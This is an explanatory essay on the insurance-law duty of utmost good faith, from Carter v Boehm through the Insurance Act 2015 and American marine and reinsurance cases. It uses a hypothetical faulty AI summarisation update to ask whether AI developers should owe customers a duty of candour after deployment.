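# The duty of utmost good faith in insurance, and whether AI developers should owe customers a duty of candour after deployment

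## What is the duty of utmost good faith?

The duty of utmost good faith is a rule of insurance law that requires each party to an insurance contract to deal honestly with the other and, before they make the contract, to volunteer the facts that matter to the risk. Lawyers often use its Latin name, *uberrima fides*. Most contracts carry no such duty, but insurance does because one side usually knows important things that the other has no practical way of finding out.

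AI products can produce the same imbalance after the sale. Suppose a company supplies an AI model to several hundred businesses, some of which use it to summarise long documents. In February an update causes the model to leave details out of the summaries. In March the company's engineers find the fault, which no customer has noticed. A duty of candour is a duty to tell people bad news that affects them without waiting to be asked. Here it would require the company to tell the businesses that have relied on those summaries for a month. Insurance law is a natural place to look for guidance, since judges in that field have argued for some 260 years about when one party to a bargain must disclose what it knows.

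### The ordinary rule

In an ordinary English contract, each side looks after its own interests. A seller may not lie, and a buyer who entered a contract because of a false statement can usually get out of it. But the seller may keep quiet. In *Smith v Hughes* (1871), a farmer sold new oats to a racehorse trainer who wanted old ones. The judges held that the farmer had no duty to correct the trainer's mistake about the age of the oats, so long as the farmer had done nothing to cause it.

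Davey (2025), in *Fair presentation of the risk in the twenty-first century*, contrasts that case with insurance, where the duty to disclose is the opposite of the practice in almost every other commercial market. Under the ordinary rule alone, the company in the example could stay silent in March. It would do wrong only if it gave a false answer to a customer who asked about the summaries.

### Carter v Boehm

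The insurance exception goes back to a dispute over a pepper-trading post in Sumatra. The historian Pearson reconstructs the facts in *Carter v Boehm*. Roger Carter ran Fort Marlborough for the English East India Company and also traded on his own account, with about £20,000 of his own goods at the fort. In September 1759, with Britain and France at war, he wrote to his brother in London asking him to buy insurance against a European attack. The same ship carried two other letters that later became important. In one, Carter and a colleague warned the Company that the fort could not hold out against the French. In the other, an agent at the Cape reported that the French had considered attacking the fort in 1758 but dropped the plan.

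The request took until the middle of April 1760 to reach Carter's brother. On 9 May he bought a policy from Charles Boehm, a merchant and a director of the Bank of England, paying £400 for £10,000 of cover if a foreign enemy took the fort at any time in the year from 16 October 1759. The French had already taken it, five weeks earlier. Sumatra was six to eight months from London by sail, so neither man could have known. (The Court of King's Bench report of *Carter v Boehm* has the brothers' names the other way round, with George as governor.)

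Boehm refused to pay. His lawyers argued that an insurer has a right to know as much as the insured knows, and that Carter had concealed both the weakness of the fort and the likelihood of an attack. The policy's broker testified that Boehm would not have underwritten it if he had seen Carter's letters. Carter's lawyers replied that every merchant on the London exchange knew the fort was weak, and that an insured person must disclose facts but need not disclose his speculations about them. A jury of merchants found for Carter, and Boehm asked for a new trial.

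Lord Mansfield, the Chief Justice, turned him down in 1766 and explained why insurance needs a special rule. The price of insurance depends on the chance of a loss, and the facts that determine that chance lie "most commonly in the knowledge of the insured only", so the insurer has to trust what the insured tells him. If the insured leaves something out, the insurer sets a price for a different risk from the one he takes on. Mansfield therefore treated the policy as void even if the insured had left the fact out by mistake. The duty also bound the insurer, who would have to return the premium if he had insured a voyage knowing that the ship had already arrived safely.

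Mansfield also set limits on the duty, and these decided the case. Either party could stay "innocently silent" about matters that both were able to judge. The insured did not have to mention what the insurer already knew, ought to have known, or had chosen not to ask about. Mansfield found that people familiar with Indian affairs knew the fort was a trading station, not a fortress, and that an underwriter in London in May 1760 could judge French naval movements better than Carter could from Sumatra the previous September. He also found that the abandoned plan of 1758 had no bearing on the period of the policy, and that Carter's worry that the French might come was a guess. He dismissed the broker's evidence as an opinion formed after the event.

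He also warned that insurers could use this rule against fraud to commit fraud themselves. Boehm had known that he was insuring a man who feared an attack, but had asked no questions and had taken the £400. If he could now avoid paying, an insurer could collect premiums on policies that he privately regarded as worthless.

So in the founding case on disclosure, the party who had kept quiet won. Pearson has some doubts about the result. A few months before the letter from the Cape arrived, the Company's agent in Batavia had passed on a third-hand report that nine French ships were heading for the fort. Carter's council discounted that report, but the later letter prompted the council to order a plan of defence. Mansfield may have given this intelligence too little weight. Even so, Pearson thinks the ruling did what Mansfield wanted, which was to make underwriters find things out for themselves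 instead of complaining after a loss that nobody had told them. Anyone who wants to apply the duty to another trade also has to accept the limit in Mansfield's reasoning, that a party need not report what the other could have learned by a sensible inquiry.

Mansfield hoped to make good faith a general principle of commercial law. He failed, and English law kept it for only a few kinds of contract, of which insurance is the best known.

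### Section 17, material facts and avoidance

Parliament put the rule into statute in section 17 of the *Marine Insurance Act 1906*, which provided that "a contract of marine insurance is a contract based upon the utmost good ...". If either party failed to observe that standard, the other could avoid the contract, which means cancelling it as though the parties had never made it. Woloniecki notes in *The duty of utmost good faith in insurance law* that the House of Lords has held that section 17 and the three sections after it express the common law for every kind of insurance, not only marine insurance.

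Under section 18, the duty required the insured to disclose every material fact before the contract was made. The Act defined a material fact as one that would "influence the judgment of a prudent insurer" in setting the premium or deciding whether to take the risk. Because this test concerns a prudent insurer in general, the courts added a second requirement, inducement, under which the insurer in the dispute must show that it would have refused the business or agreed to it only on different terms if it had known the missing fact.

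For example, a warehouse owner pays £5,000 to insure a building and does not mention two small fires in the past three years. Any prudent insurer would want to know about the fires, so they are material. The underwriter shows that she would have charged £10,000 had she known, so the omission induced the contract. A flood then does £200,000 of damage. Under the 1906 Act the insurer could avoid the policy, return the £5,000 and pay nothing, although the fires had nothing to do with the flood and the owner had forgotten them.

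The inducement requirement sometimes protects an insured who failed to disclose something. In *Niramax v Zurich* (2021), a case that Davey discusses, a waste-management firm had not disclosed that an earlier insurer had imposed special terms on it. But Zurich based its price only on the sum insured, the type of trade and the record of losses. The junior underwriter had also put the firm in the wrong trade category and charged too little. Zurich argued that full disclosure would have sent the file to a senior colleague, who would have spotted this unrelated error and raised the price. The Court of Appeal rejected the argument because the non-disclosure had to be an effective cause of Zurich accepting worse terms, and it was not enough that disclosure would have exposed the error by chance.

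Judges came to dislike the remedy. In *Kausar v Eagle Star* (2000), one appeal judge called avoidance for non-disclosure "a drastic remedy" because it lets an insurer walk away after discovering that the risk was bad, leaving the insured without the protection he had paid for. Davey adds that, with strict remedies in general, judges who expect an unjust outcome grow reluctant to find any breach. The Insurance Act 2015 has since removed avoidance from section 17 and introduced proportionate remedies for honest omissions in business insurance. The warehouse owner, who paid half the proper premium, would now normally receive half the claim.

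All of this applies before the parties make their contract. Woloniecki points out that Mansfield did not consider what they owed each other afterwards, and that nineteenth-century lawyers understood the insured to have no duty to pass on material facts learned later. The 1906 Act left this somewhat unclear, because sections 18 and 20 refer to the time before the contract is concluded, while section 17 has no such limit.

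### Who holds the hidden facts

Mansfield described what economists call information asymmetry, in which one party to a deal knows important facts that the other cannot easily learn. The classic account is Akerlof (1970), *The Market for "Lemons"*, which uses the example of second-hand cars and calls the bad ones lemons. Autor (2004), *Private Information, Adverse Selection and Market Failure*, a set of lecture notes, gives a numerical example. A good car is worth $2,000 to a buyer and $1,600 to its owner, while a lemon is worth $1,000 to a buyer and $800 to its owner. Only the owners know which kind they have. If half the cars are lemons, buyers will pay no more than the average value, $1,500. Owners of good cars will not sell at that price, and once buyers realise that only lemons remain, the price drops to $1,000 or less. The trade in good cars disappears even though nobody has lied, and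 so does the $400 gain that each sale would have produced.

Akerlof applied the same reasoning to health insurance for older Americans. Applicants know more about their own health than the insurer does, so each rise in the premium drives away the healthier ones and leaves a group that costs more to insure. He cites a 1956 survey in which 63 per cent of people aged 45 to 54 had hospital insurance, compared with 31 per cent of those over 65.

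Autor also describes how sellers can come to disclose quality without a legal duty. When quality is cheap to prove, the best sellers prove theirs. Buyers then think less of those who stay silent, so the next best sellers find that they must prove theirs too, until nearly all have done so. This depends on proof being cheap and credible, and on buyers noticing silence and drawing the right conclusion from it. A customer with no reason to suspect a fault is poorly placed to do that.

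Defenders of the insurance duty usually argue that, because the insured already has the facts, making him disclose them saves the insurer the cost of a separate investigation and lets the parties reach a bargain quickly. Davey suspects that this partly reverses cause and effect. Insurers may have come to trade quickly because the law gave them the information, and other markets in contracts that depend on chance have grown up without any such rule. If that is right, the insurance duty was one workable choice among several, and the fact that one party knows more than the other does not prove that a trade needs such a duty.

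In insurance, the buyer usually holds the hidden facts, such as the state of the warehouse, the history of fires or an illness. With an AI product it is usually the seller, because the developer has the test results and the complaints of all its customers, while each customer sees only its own use. This difference alone does not defeat the comparison, because Mansfield's duty bound both sides and applied to whichever one knew the facts. But a developer's duty would resemble the insurer's half of the rule, on which the early cases offer much less guidance.

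### What "duty of candour" means

The phrase "duty of candour" comes from English public law and hospital regulation, not insurance. In public law it describes what a government body owes when someone challenges its decision in court. The legal charity Public Law Project (2019) quotes the best-known statement of the duty, from the *Huddleston* case of 1986, where the court wanted such cases conducted "with all the cards face upwards on the table", since most of the cards start in the authority's hands. According to Administrative Law Matters' *An Introduction to the Duty of Candour*, the authority owes this duty to the court, must disclose material that embarrasses it or damages its case, and cannot meet the duty by handing over an undigested pile of documents.

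The hospital version is closer to the AI question, because the provider owes it to the person affected by the failure. It began as a term in National Health Service contracts in April 2013 and became a statutory duty in November 2014 (Bevan Brittan, 2015). Section 81 of the *Care Act 2014* required ministers to include such a duty in the regulations for health and social care providers, so that patients would learn of unexpected or unintended incidents in their care.

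The Care Quality Commission, which inspects hospitals and care homes, reproduces the regulation in *Regulations for service providers and managers*. Once a hospital becomes aware of a notifiable incident, it must tell the patient in person as soon as reasonably practicable. It must give a true account of all the facts it knows at that date, explain what further enquiries it thinks appropriate, and apologise. It must then send a written notice with the results of those enquiries. For a health service body, an incident is notifiable only if it was unintended or unexpected and a health professional reasonably thinks that it has caused, or could cause, death or harm above a set level. Private providers have a narrower definition, which generally covers only incidents that appear to have caused harm already.

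The idea is still spreading in Britain. A government bill to create a "Hillsborough Law", named after the 1989 football-stadium disaster and the official cover-up that followed, reached the House of Lords in July 2026. The Ministry of Justice's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2026) describe a duty that would be "always on". Officials with relevant information would have to come forward to an inquiry before being asked, and could face criminal penalties if they did not.

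Unlike a duty not to lie, a duty of candour would require the company in the original example to tell customers about the fault even if none of them asked. If a customer writes on 10 March to ask whether anything is wrong with the summaries, and the company replies that all is well, the company has lied. But if no customer writes, the company can say nothing for a year without lying, and the customers who suspect nothing are the least likely to write. Any engineer would point out that in March the company may know that the summaries are defective without yet knowing why. Under the hospital rule, a hospital in that position has to report what it knows now and send the rest later. On the same pattern, the company's duty would begin in March, when it learned of the fault, even though the harm began in February.

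## What does English law require after an insurance contract is made?

English law expects both parties to an insurance contract to stay honest while it runs, but rarely obliges either to volunteer information. English courts do recognise a duty of good faith after the contract is made, contrary to a common summary. *Claims Co-operation and Good Faith*, a chapter of *Law of Insurance Contracts* that its editors reviewed in November 2025, quotes Lord Hobhouse's statement that utmost good faith "does not come to an end when the contract has been made". *The post-contractual duty of good faith*, in *Good Faith and Insurance Contracts*, calls the point reasonably settled and cites *Britton v Royal Insurance* (1866), where the judge expected "perfect good faith" from a policyholder making a claim.

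Judges have nonetheless required very little disclosure under the continuing duty, largely because of the remedy for breach. Until 2016 the only remedy in section 17 of the Marine Insurance Act was avoidance, so a judge who found a breach halfway through a policy might have had to wipe out cover for earlier losses unrelated to the breach.

### The Litsion Pride and the retreat from it

The duty reached its high point in 1985. The owners of the *Litsion Pride* had insured the ship against war risks. The policy kept her covered if she entered certain war zones, but the owners had to tell the underwriters as soon as practicable and pay an extra premium. They sent her into such a zone without telling anyone. Two days after she was lost there, they wrote to their brokers announcing the voyage and backdated the letter to the day she had entered. Mr Justice Hirst ruled for the underwriters. He treated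 the letter as a fraud connected with the claim, but his reasoning also suggested that even blameworthy silence short of fraud could breach section 17.

According to Insurance Law Monthly's *Marine Insurance*, insurers then argued many times that they could escape a claim, or the whole policy, because the policyholder had left something out. Lord Justice Longmore explained why this argument appealed to insurers in the Court of Appeal's *K/S Merc-Scandia XXXXII v Certain Lloyd's Underwriters & Ors* (2001), known as *The Mercandian Continent*. Avoiding the policy freed the insurer from every other claim in the policy year, and insurers argued that they did not have to show that the breach was serious or had harmed them. On that argument, a shipowner could have lost a valid £1 million claim from March by misleading the insurer about a £10,000 claim in September.

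In *New Hampshire v MGN* (1997), the insurers had a right to cancel the policy by giving notice. The Court of Appeal held that the policyholder did not have to keep disclosing material facts to help them decide whether to use it. Lord Justice Staughton saw some force in reading section 17 as a general duty on both parties at all times, but he doubted whether anyone had treated the law that way in practice.

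Four years later, Longmore briefly justified the rule by saying that an insurer cannot require disclosure of facts showing that he "has made a bad bargain". Suppose a shopkeeper pays £2,000 in January for a year's fire insurance, and in April a fireworks store opens next door. The insurer would have charged £5,000 if it had known in January. By April the price is fixed, so the news is useful to the insurer only if it can get out of the contract. But the shopkeeper paid the £2,000 so that the insurer would carry the risk of such changes for a year. If she had to report the fireworks store and the insurer could then cancel, she could lose her cover just when she needed it more. Insurers that want this kind of news can ask for a policy clause requiring it, and many do.

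This reasoning depends on the insurer having already made its decision, whereas a business that runs documents through a faulty AI model every day is still deciding whether to rely on the results.

### The Star Sea

The leading case is the House of Lords' *Manifest Shipping Company Ltd v Uni-Polaris Shipping Company Ltd (Star Sea)* (2001). The *Star Sea* was a refrigerated cargo ship insured for $3.2 million, one of about 40 vessels that the Kollakis group insured together. In May 1990, two days after she left Nicaragua, the third engineer accidentally started a fire in the engine-room workshop with an oxyacetylene torch. The master waited about two and a half hours before using the carbon dioxide system, which did not put the fire out, and the fire spread to the accommodation.

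The underwriters argued first that the owners had knowingly sent an unseaworthy ship to sea, because they had "blind-eye knowledge" of her defects. That would have required the owners to suspect the truth and choose not to look into it, and the trial judge had made no finding that they did. The underwriters also argued that the owners had failed to make proper disclosure after the litigation began. According to a digest of the case, *Manifest Shipping Co Ltd v Uni-Polaris Shipping Co Ltd and Others*, the owners had withheld a privileged expert report said to bear on the unseaworthiness allegation. The underwriters claimed that this "culpable non-disclosure" breached section 17 and entitled them to avoid the entire contract.

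The judges rejected this. Lord Clyde pointed out that an insurer deciding whether to take on a risk depends heavily on the policyholder's openness, while an insurer defending a claim in court can use the court's procedures to get the facts it needs. He thought good faith could reasonably require a very high degree of openness when the parties make the contract, but saw no justification for insisting on the same degree afterwards. He considered confining section 17 to the negotiations, but concluded that this solution was "past praying for".

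After *The Star Sea*, a policyholder making a claim owes the insurer only honesty, and once the parties are in litigation the rules of court replace the duty of good faith. Lord Hobhouse added that *The Litsion Pride* "should not any longer be treated as a sound statement of the law". The policy in that case did cover the loss, because it kept the ship insured in the war zone. More generally, Lord Hobhouse said that parties can agree in their contract what happens if one of them behaves badly, so courts should hesitate to impose a rule of their own, especially one that benefits only one side and does so out of all proportion.

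*The Fraudulent Devices Principle* (Devereux Chambers, 2014) describes how the Court of Appeal applied the rule on litigation in *Agapitos v Agnew* (2002). After a fire on a ship, the insurers learned during the court case that two workmen had sworn statements about when "hot works" on board had begun. If the statements were right, the insurers might have had a complete defence. They asked to add an allegation that the owner had breached the duty of good faith by lying about the dates. The court refused because the rules of procedure had by then replaced the duty.

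### The Mercandian Continent

*The Star Sea* left open what should happen when a policyholder commits fraud for some purpose other than making a claim. That question arose in *The Mercandian Continent*. A firm of ship repairers in Trinidad had liability insurance, which pays what the policyholder owes to other people. A ship's engine was damaged because someone had not tightened its bolts properly, and the shipowners blamed the repairers. The insurers took over the defence and appointed solicitors.

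A Trinidadian lawyer wrongly advised that local law put a lower cap on the repairers' liability than English law did, so the repairers and their insurers both had reason to want a trial in Trinidad. But the repairers' assistant general manager had apparently agreed to a trial in London. In 1992 the solicitors asked for documents about his authority to agree to this. The two brothers who ran the firm fabricated a letter, dated July 1988 and bearing the forged signature of the shipowners' technical director, which said that only the brothers could discuss the claim.

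The forgery was discovered within about six months, and the insurers declared the policy void. The shipowners later won their case against the repairers, who then went into liquidation. The shipowners therefore sued the insurers directly under a 1930 statute. The insurers' barrister argued that any dishonesty by a policyholder, however trivial, allowed the insurer to avoid the policy.

The policy required the repairers to keep the underwriters "fully advised". Longmore held that they had broken this term, but that the breach was no defence to the claim because the lie had done the insurers no serious harm. He also held that section 17 lets an insurer avoid a policy for post-contract fraud only if the fraud affects its ultimate liability and is grave enough to justify terminating the contract for breach. The forged letter met neither condition. Trinidad had the same cap as England, so the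 place of trial made no difference to what the insurers owed, and the brothers had aimed the deception at the shipowners. It would be "absurdly disproportionate" to let the insurers escape a debt they had always owed.

Longmore did accept that the duty not to commit material fraud lasts throughout the contract. In working out how far anything beyond that duty extends, he went through the situations in which earlier judges had discussed post-contract good faith:

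| Situation | What good faith requires | What follows from a breach |
|---|---|---|
| The policyholder makes a claim | Honesty | The policyholder loses the claim, though judges disagree about whether this rule comes from good faith at all |
| One party asks to change the risk | Good faith in negotiating the change | The other can avoid the change, but not the original policy |
| The parties renew the policy | Good faith in negotiating the renewal | The other can avoid the renewal, but not the earlier policy |
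| The policyholder relies on a clause that keeps cover going when circumstances change | Good faith in using the clause | Never avoidance of the whole policy |
| The insurer has a right to cancel | No duty to disclose | Nothing |
| The insurer asks for information during the policy | Possibly good faith in answering, if the contract entitles the insurer to the information | Ordinary contract remedies |
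| The insurer takes over the policyholder's defence | Good faith on both sides | Ordinary contract remedies |
| The parties are in litigation | Nothing beyond the rules of court | Whatever those rules provide |

Longmore regarded changes and renewals as new bargains, not as examples of a continuing duty. If a factory owner asks in June to add a second building to her policy, the insurer has a new risk to price and needs to know that the building has dangerous wiring. If she hides this, the insurer can avoid the cover on the second building, while the first stays insured. Renewal works the same way for the whole policy. In January the shopkeeper must tell the insurer about the fireworks store that she did not have to mention in April. In each case the ordinary pre-contract duty applies again, which matters for AI products sold on renewable subscriptions.

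Longmore thought that information rights and control of the defence were probably the only true examples of post-contract good faith. Information rights usually appear in liability policies and in reinsurance, where a reinsurer depends on records that only the ceding insurer holds. In *Phoenix v Halvanon* (1985), Hobhouse, then a trial judge, held that the ceding insurer had to keep proper records and let the reinsurer see them. He based this mainly on an implied term, which a court reads into a contract because the arrangement would not work without it, and said that good faith would probably lead to the same result. Without such a right, an insurer may ask any question, but the policyholder's only duty is not to mislead it if he answers.

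An insurer's control of the defence is dangerous for the policyholder because the insurer is spending money he may need. Suppose a policy pays up to £1 million including legal costs. If the insurer spends £400,000 on lawyers and the court then awards £900,000 against the policyholder, only £600,000 of cover remains and he must pay the other £300,000 himself. Soyer and Tettenborn (2016), in *Mapping (Utmost) Good Faith in Insurance Law*, cite *Groom v Crocker* (1939), where an insurer admitted that the motorist it insured was at fault in order to protect its own private arrangement with another insurer. The Court of Appeal held that an insurer may choose tactics only in what it honestly considers the common interest of itself and the policyholder.

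In both situations, the duty depends on the contract having already given one party either a right to be told something or power over the other's affairs. Neither situation creates a general duty to volunteer bad news.

### A lie that made no difference

The UK Supreme Court's *Versloot Dredging BV and anr v HDI Gerling Industrie Versicherung AG* (2016) extended the concern with proportion to claims. Water had flooded a ship's engine room and wrecked the main engine, and the owners claimed about €3.2 million. They told the insurers' solicitors that, according to the crew, the bilge alarm had sounded at noon but nobody could investigate because the ship was rolling in heavy weather. The crew had not said this. The owners hoped to speed up payment and draw attention away from any defects they might be responsible for. A peril of the seas had caused the damage, and the insurers were liable whatever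 had happened with the alarm.

The lower courts held that the lie forfeited the claim, but the Supreme Court disagreed by four to one. A lie now defeats a claim only if it is relevant to the policyholder's right to payment on the facts as the court later finds them. Invented and dishonestly exaggerated claims are still forfeited. Soyer (2016), in *Case Comment*, wrote that the decision hit the market "like a bombshell", because for more than a decade people had assumed that a lie likely to help secure a settlement made the claim fraudulent.

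Lord Mance, who dissented, would have refused payment where the lie significantly improved the policyholder's prospects at the time he told it. His approach fits the traditional aim of deterrence. Lord Hobhouse had explained in *The Star Sea* that a dishonest policyholder must not be able to think he will gain if the fraud works and lose nothing if it fails. The majority replied that the insurer also loses nothing when it pays a debt it has owed since the day of the loss. CMS's *Insurance* reports Lord Sumption's view that even insurance law is more concerned with how bad faith affects the risk than with punishing it.

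*Versloot* also weakened the best-known supposed example of a post-contract duty, the rule against fraudulent claims. Clyde & Co's *Fraudulent Devices* (2016) notes that the court rejected the argument that this rule is merely an expression of utmost good faith.

### When the insurer keeps silent

In all of these disputes except *Groom*, the insurer complained about the policyholder. Mansfield's duty in *Carter v Boehm* also bound the insurer, but avoiding the contract is nearly useless to a policyholder, who wants to be paid and would get back only the premium.

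*Banque Keyser Ullmann v Skandia* (1990) shows how poorly the remedy can suit the facts. Swiss banks lent money to companies controlled by a fraudster named Ballestero, secured by gemstones that proved worthless and backed by credit insurance. A broker's employee, Mr Lee, had issued notes confirming cover that he had not yet obtained. In 1980 someone at one of the insurers discovered this and did not tell the banks, which carried on lending. When Ballestero's companies defaulted, the insurers refused to pay because the policies excluded losses caused by fraud, and the banks sued for the money they had lent after the insurer failed to tell them.

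The Court of Appeal agreed that, before the contract is made, an insurer must disclose facts about the nature of the risk, or about whether a claim would be recoverable, that a sensible buyer would weigh in deciding whether to insure with that company. It found that the insurers had broken this duty, but held that a breach by non-disclosure gives no right to damages, so the banks recovered nothing. The House of Lords decided against the banks on other grounds, and two of the judges endorsed the ruling on damages.

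That duty applied before the contract was made, but the facts resemble those of an AI developer that finds a fault and lets its customers keep relying on the product. There is even less authority for a duty to speak up after the contract is made. Soyer and Tettenborn, relying on a Canadian case, conclude that an insurer has no general good-faith duty to keep its policyholder informed.

Other judges have doubted that the remedy can be so limited. In *Cox v Bankside* (1995), Lord Bingham said he could not for an instant accept that a policyholder whose insurer mishandled his defence had no right except to cancel the policy. *Drake v Provident* (2003) suggested that good faith might also restrict how an insurer uses its own right to avoid the policy. In that case, Dr Singh had renewed his car insurance without disclosing a speeding conviction. Under the insurer's pricing system, the conviction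 mattered only in combination with an earlier accident, which was recorded as his wife's fault but was actually the other driver's.

The Court of Appeal held that the insurer could not avoid the policy, since the full facts would not have changed the premium. Two of the judges added that an insurer which knew the truth about the accident, or turned a blind eye to it, would act in bad faith by avoiding. Lord Justice Pill thought that good faith also required the insurer to ask Dr Singh about the accident before taking such a drastic step, but his colleagues would not go that far.

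### What the Insurance Act 2015 left behind

Section 14 of the Insurance Act 2015 abolished any rule of law that let a party avoid an insurance contract because the other had not observed utmost good faith. The Act came into force on 12 August 2016 (Ashfords, *Versloot Dredging, Collateral Lies and the Insurance Act 2015*). The Act has separate rules on presenting the risk and on fraudulent claims. Section 17 of the Marine Insurance Act 1906 keeps its opening statement of the principle but no longer provides a remedy.

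Under *Banque Keyser Ullmann*, a breach of the duty gives no damages, and now it gives no avoidance either, so it is hard to see what a breach could lead to. The Law Commissions, the official law reform bodies for England and Wales and for Scotland, expected roughly this result. They saw the surviving words as an "interpretative principle", a guide to reading insurance contracts, which would create new rights only in extremely rare and hard cases.

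Soyer and Tettenborn, both law professors at Swansea University, think the duty still has substance. They read *Banque Keyser Ullmann* as ruling out damages only where the breach is non-disclosure. Courts also have other tools, such as stopping a party from using a contractual right, or from relying on a limit of cover after it has mishandled the other party's defence. Soyer and Tettenborn are equally doubtful about the interpretative principle, because the ordinary rules for reading commercial contracts already give effect to the parties' shared purpose.

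They also argue for a duty to correct mistakes. If a policy gives the wrong address for a building and the insurer realises this, the insurer should not be able to wait for a fire and then say that it never insured the place. More broadly, they think each party should do what is reasonable, including providing information, to help the contract work as intended, unless the contract provides otherwise.

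Some of their support comes from courts abroad, which have gone further than English courts. A South Australian court held in 1990 that a car insurer had failed in utmost good faith by not warning its customer about an unexpected exclusion connected with alloy wheels. In 1993 a German court considered a business policy that stopped covering the firm's belongings when it moved premises. The court held that once the insurer found out about the move, good faith obliged it to warn the customer. This is very nearly a duty of candour, but it rests on a general duty of good faith in German law that English contract law does not have.

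Soyer and Tettenborn suggest an indirect route to damages in English law. In *Conlon v Simms* (2006), a solicitor had negotiated a partnership without revealing his past misconduct. The courts accepted that, where someone has a duty to speak, deliberate silence can count as a false statement in a claim for deceit. If that is right, which they concede is controversial, a policyholder might recover damages from an insurer that deliberately kept quiet. But this works only where the insurer already has a duty to speak.

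Their argument is convincing where one party controls the other's defence or knowingly profits from the other's mistake, because the courts have already intervened in such cases or said that they would. It is weaker for a duty to volunteer information during the policy, where *New Hampshire v MGN* is still good law.

### Late payment and the regulator

Policyholders have gained more from statute and regulation than from section 17. In *Sprung v Royal Insurance*, a Court of Appeal case from the 1990s, vandals damaged a factory owner's machinery and his insurer wrongly refused to pay. He could not afford the repairs and lost his business. The court gave him no damages for that loss, because English law treated the insurance money as damages and did not award damages for the late payment of damages.

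Parliament reversed this with section 13A of the Insurance Act 2015, which applies to contracts made from 4 May 2017. Under it, every insurance contract includes an implied promise by the insurer to pay valid claims within a reasonable time, including time to investigate. A policyholder can claim damages for losses caused by a breach. An insurer with reasonable grounds for disputing a claim does not break the promise merely by refusing to pay while the dispute continues. In *Quadra v XL* (2022), a grain trader won its claim on the policy but got no damages for delay, because the insurers had reasonable, though mistaken, grounds for disputing the claim.

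The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates insurers' treatment of customers, also requires insurers to handle claims promptly and fairly, give policyholders reasonable guidance on making a claim and suitable information about its progress, and not reject claims unreasonably. Since July 2023 its Consumer Duty has required firms to act in good faith towards retail customers, defined as being honest, dealing fairly and openly, and acting consistently with those customers' reasonable expectations. A firm that learns from complaints or its own monitoring that it has caused customers foreseeable harm must take appropriate action to put things right, including compensation where appropriate.

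This last rule is much closer to a duty of candour than anything in the cases, since a firm can seldom compensate people without telling them what went wrong. Customers cannot sue for breach of the Consumer Duty, so they must rely on the regulator or complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can order a firm to pay. The Duty also excludes large commercial risks, such as the ships insured in *The Star Sea* and *Versloot*.

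## What do American courts require after an insurance contract is made, and why do they go further?

American courts sometimes require an insurer to volunteer information while the contract is running, and they can award damages if it stays silent. How much they require depends on the type of insurance. In marine insurance, most federal appeals courts still apply Mansfield's rule, but mainly as a duty to disclose facts before the contract is made. In reinsurance, an insurer that has passed on part of its risk must warn its reinsurer about losses the reinsurer may have to cover. Ordinary policies, such as health, fire and liability cover, come under the implied covenant of good faith and fair dealing, a promise, which American law reads into every contract, that neither side will deprive the other of the contract's benefits.

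### Marine insurance

The First Circuit, the federal appeals court for Puerto Rico and part of New England, decided *Catlin (Syndicate 2003) at Lloyd's v. San Juan Towing and Marine Services* in 2015. The case concerned a floating drydock, which partly sinks to let a ship in and then lifts it out of the water for repairs. San Juan Towing bought the dock in 2006 for $1,050,000. By April 2011 it knew the hull had deteriorated and was offering the dock for sale at $800,000. That month it insured the dock with Catlin, a Lloyd's of London syndicate. San Juan Towing's broker mentioned that the previous insurer had covered the dock for $1,750,000, and Catlin did not ask about the dock's value or condition. In September someone left a hose running into a ballast tank, and the dock sank.

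San Juan Towing claimed $1,750,000. The court held that Catlin could void the policy because San Juan Towing had not disclosed the price it had paid for the dock, the dock's real value or the rust. Under Puerto Rico's general insurance code, these omissions would have defeated the claim only if they had contributed to the loss, but those rules do not apply to ocean marine insurance. An English court applying the Insurance Act 2015 might only reduce the payment.

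Five other federal appeals courts had already treated the duty as settled maritime law. Only the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, has refused to do so. In *Certain Underwriters v. Inlet Fisheries* (2008), the Ninth Circuit quoted an older explanation for the rule, that underwriters in London could once learn about ships in distant seas only from the shipowners. Marwedel and Espinoza, in *Dagger, Shield, or Double-Edged Sword?* (2009), point out that modern underwriters have surveyors, agents around the world and the internet. They ask whether an insurer should still be able to demand every relevant fact without asking questions, which was also Mansfield's complaint about Boehm.

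These cases reveal little about a continuing duty. Marwedel and Espinoza found that insurers were almost the only parties using the marine doctrine, which they used to void policies. Policyholders had only begun to argue that it also governed how insurers underwrote risks and handled claims. The First Circuit cited Schoenbaum's *The Duty of Utmost Good Faith in Marine Insurance Law* (1998) when it described marine insurance as the only field where the American doctrine survives. But American judges have also applied the phrase "utmost good faith" to reinsurance, where they have asked for much more after the contract is made.

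### Unigard v North River

The most useful reinsurance case is *Unigard Sec. Ins. Co. v. North River Ins. Co.* (1993), decided by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York. In 1974 North River sold a $30 million liability policy to Owens-Corning Fiberglass, which faced claims for asbestos injuries. The policy would pay only after the insurance beneath it had run out. North River reinsured all of its risk under the policy, and Unigard took one-sixth. Their contract required North River to give Unigard prompt notice of any accident that seemed likely to involve the reinsurance. It also allowed Unigard to take part in defending claims, at its own expense.

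By 1983 injured people had filed about 25,000 lawsuits against asbestos producers. The litigation had cost an estimated $1 billion by the end of 1982, and less than 40 per cent of that money had reached the victims. In June 1985 a group of producers and insurers therefore signed the Wellington Agreement, which created a central office with exclusive authority to settle, defend or pay every asbestos claim against the members.

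The agreement replaced arguments about individual policies with formulas. One divided the cost of claims among the producers, mainly according to how many claims each faced and what its past claims had cost. Another divided each producer's share among its insurers according to how much of the time between the victim's first exposure and diagnosis their policies covered. If that period was twenty years and a policy covered two of them, the policy would pay roughly a tenth. When one policy ran out, the policy above it took over. When an insurer had not joined, the insurers on either side of the gap paid its share.

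Crum & Forster, North River's parent company, signed for its subsidiaries. A year earlier it had sent Unigard a telex asking what reinsurers thought of the plan. But the telex mentioned only treaties, which reinsure whole classes of policies, while Unigard's contract with North River covered this single policy. The telex was also addressed to a man who had left Unigard two months before. Unigard did not receive notice of a possible loss on the policy until September 1987, and in January 1988 it refused to pay.

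The Second Circuit held, contrary to the trial judge, that the notice clause required North River to tell Unigard that it had signed the agreement. When North River signed, the central office had about 40,000 claims pending. Owens-Corning had been settling its claims for about $10,000 each, so the court estimated its exposure at $400 million. Only $337 million of cover remained beneath the North River policy. Even without counting future claims, these figures created a reasonable possibility that the loss would reach Unigard.

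The court held that good faith required the same notice. The formulas could make North River pay claims that it did not owe under its own policy, and the agreement took away Unigard's right to help defend claims. The court said that even minimal good faith required a company to report a new agreement that changed the reinsurance so much. It therefore did not need to decide whether the duty should still be called "utmost", though some commentators had argued that heavy environmental losses had turned reinsurance into an ordinary market in which buyers had to look out for themselves.

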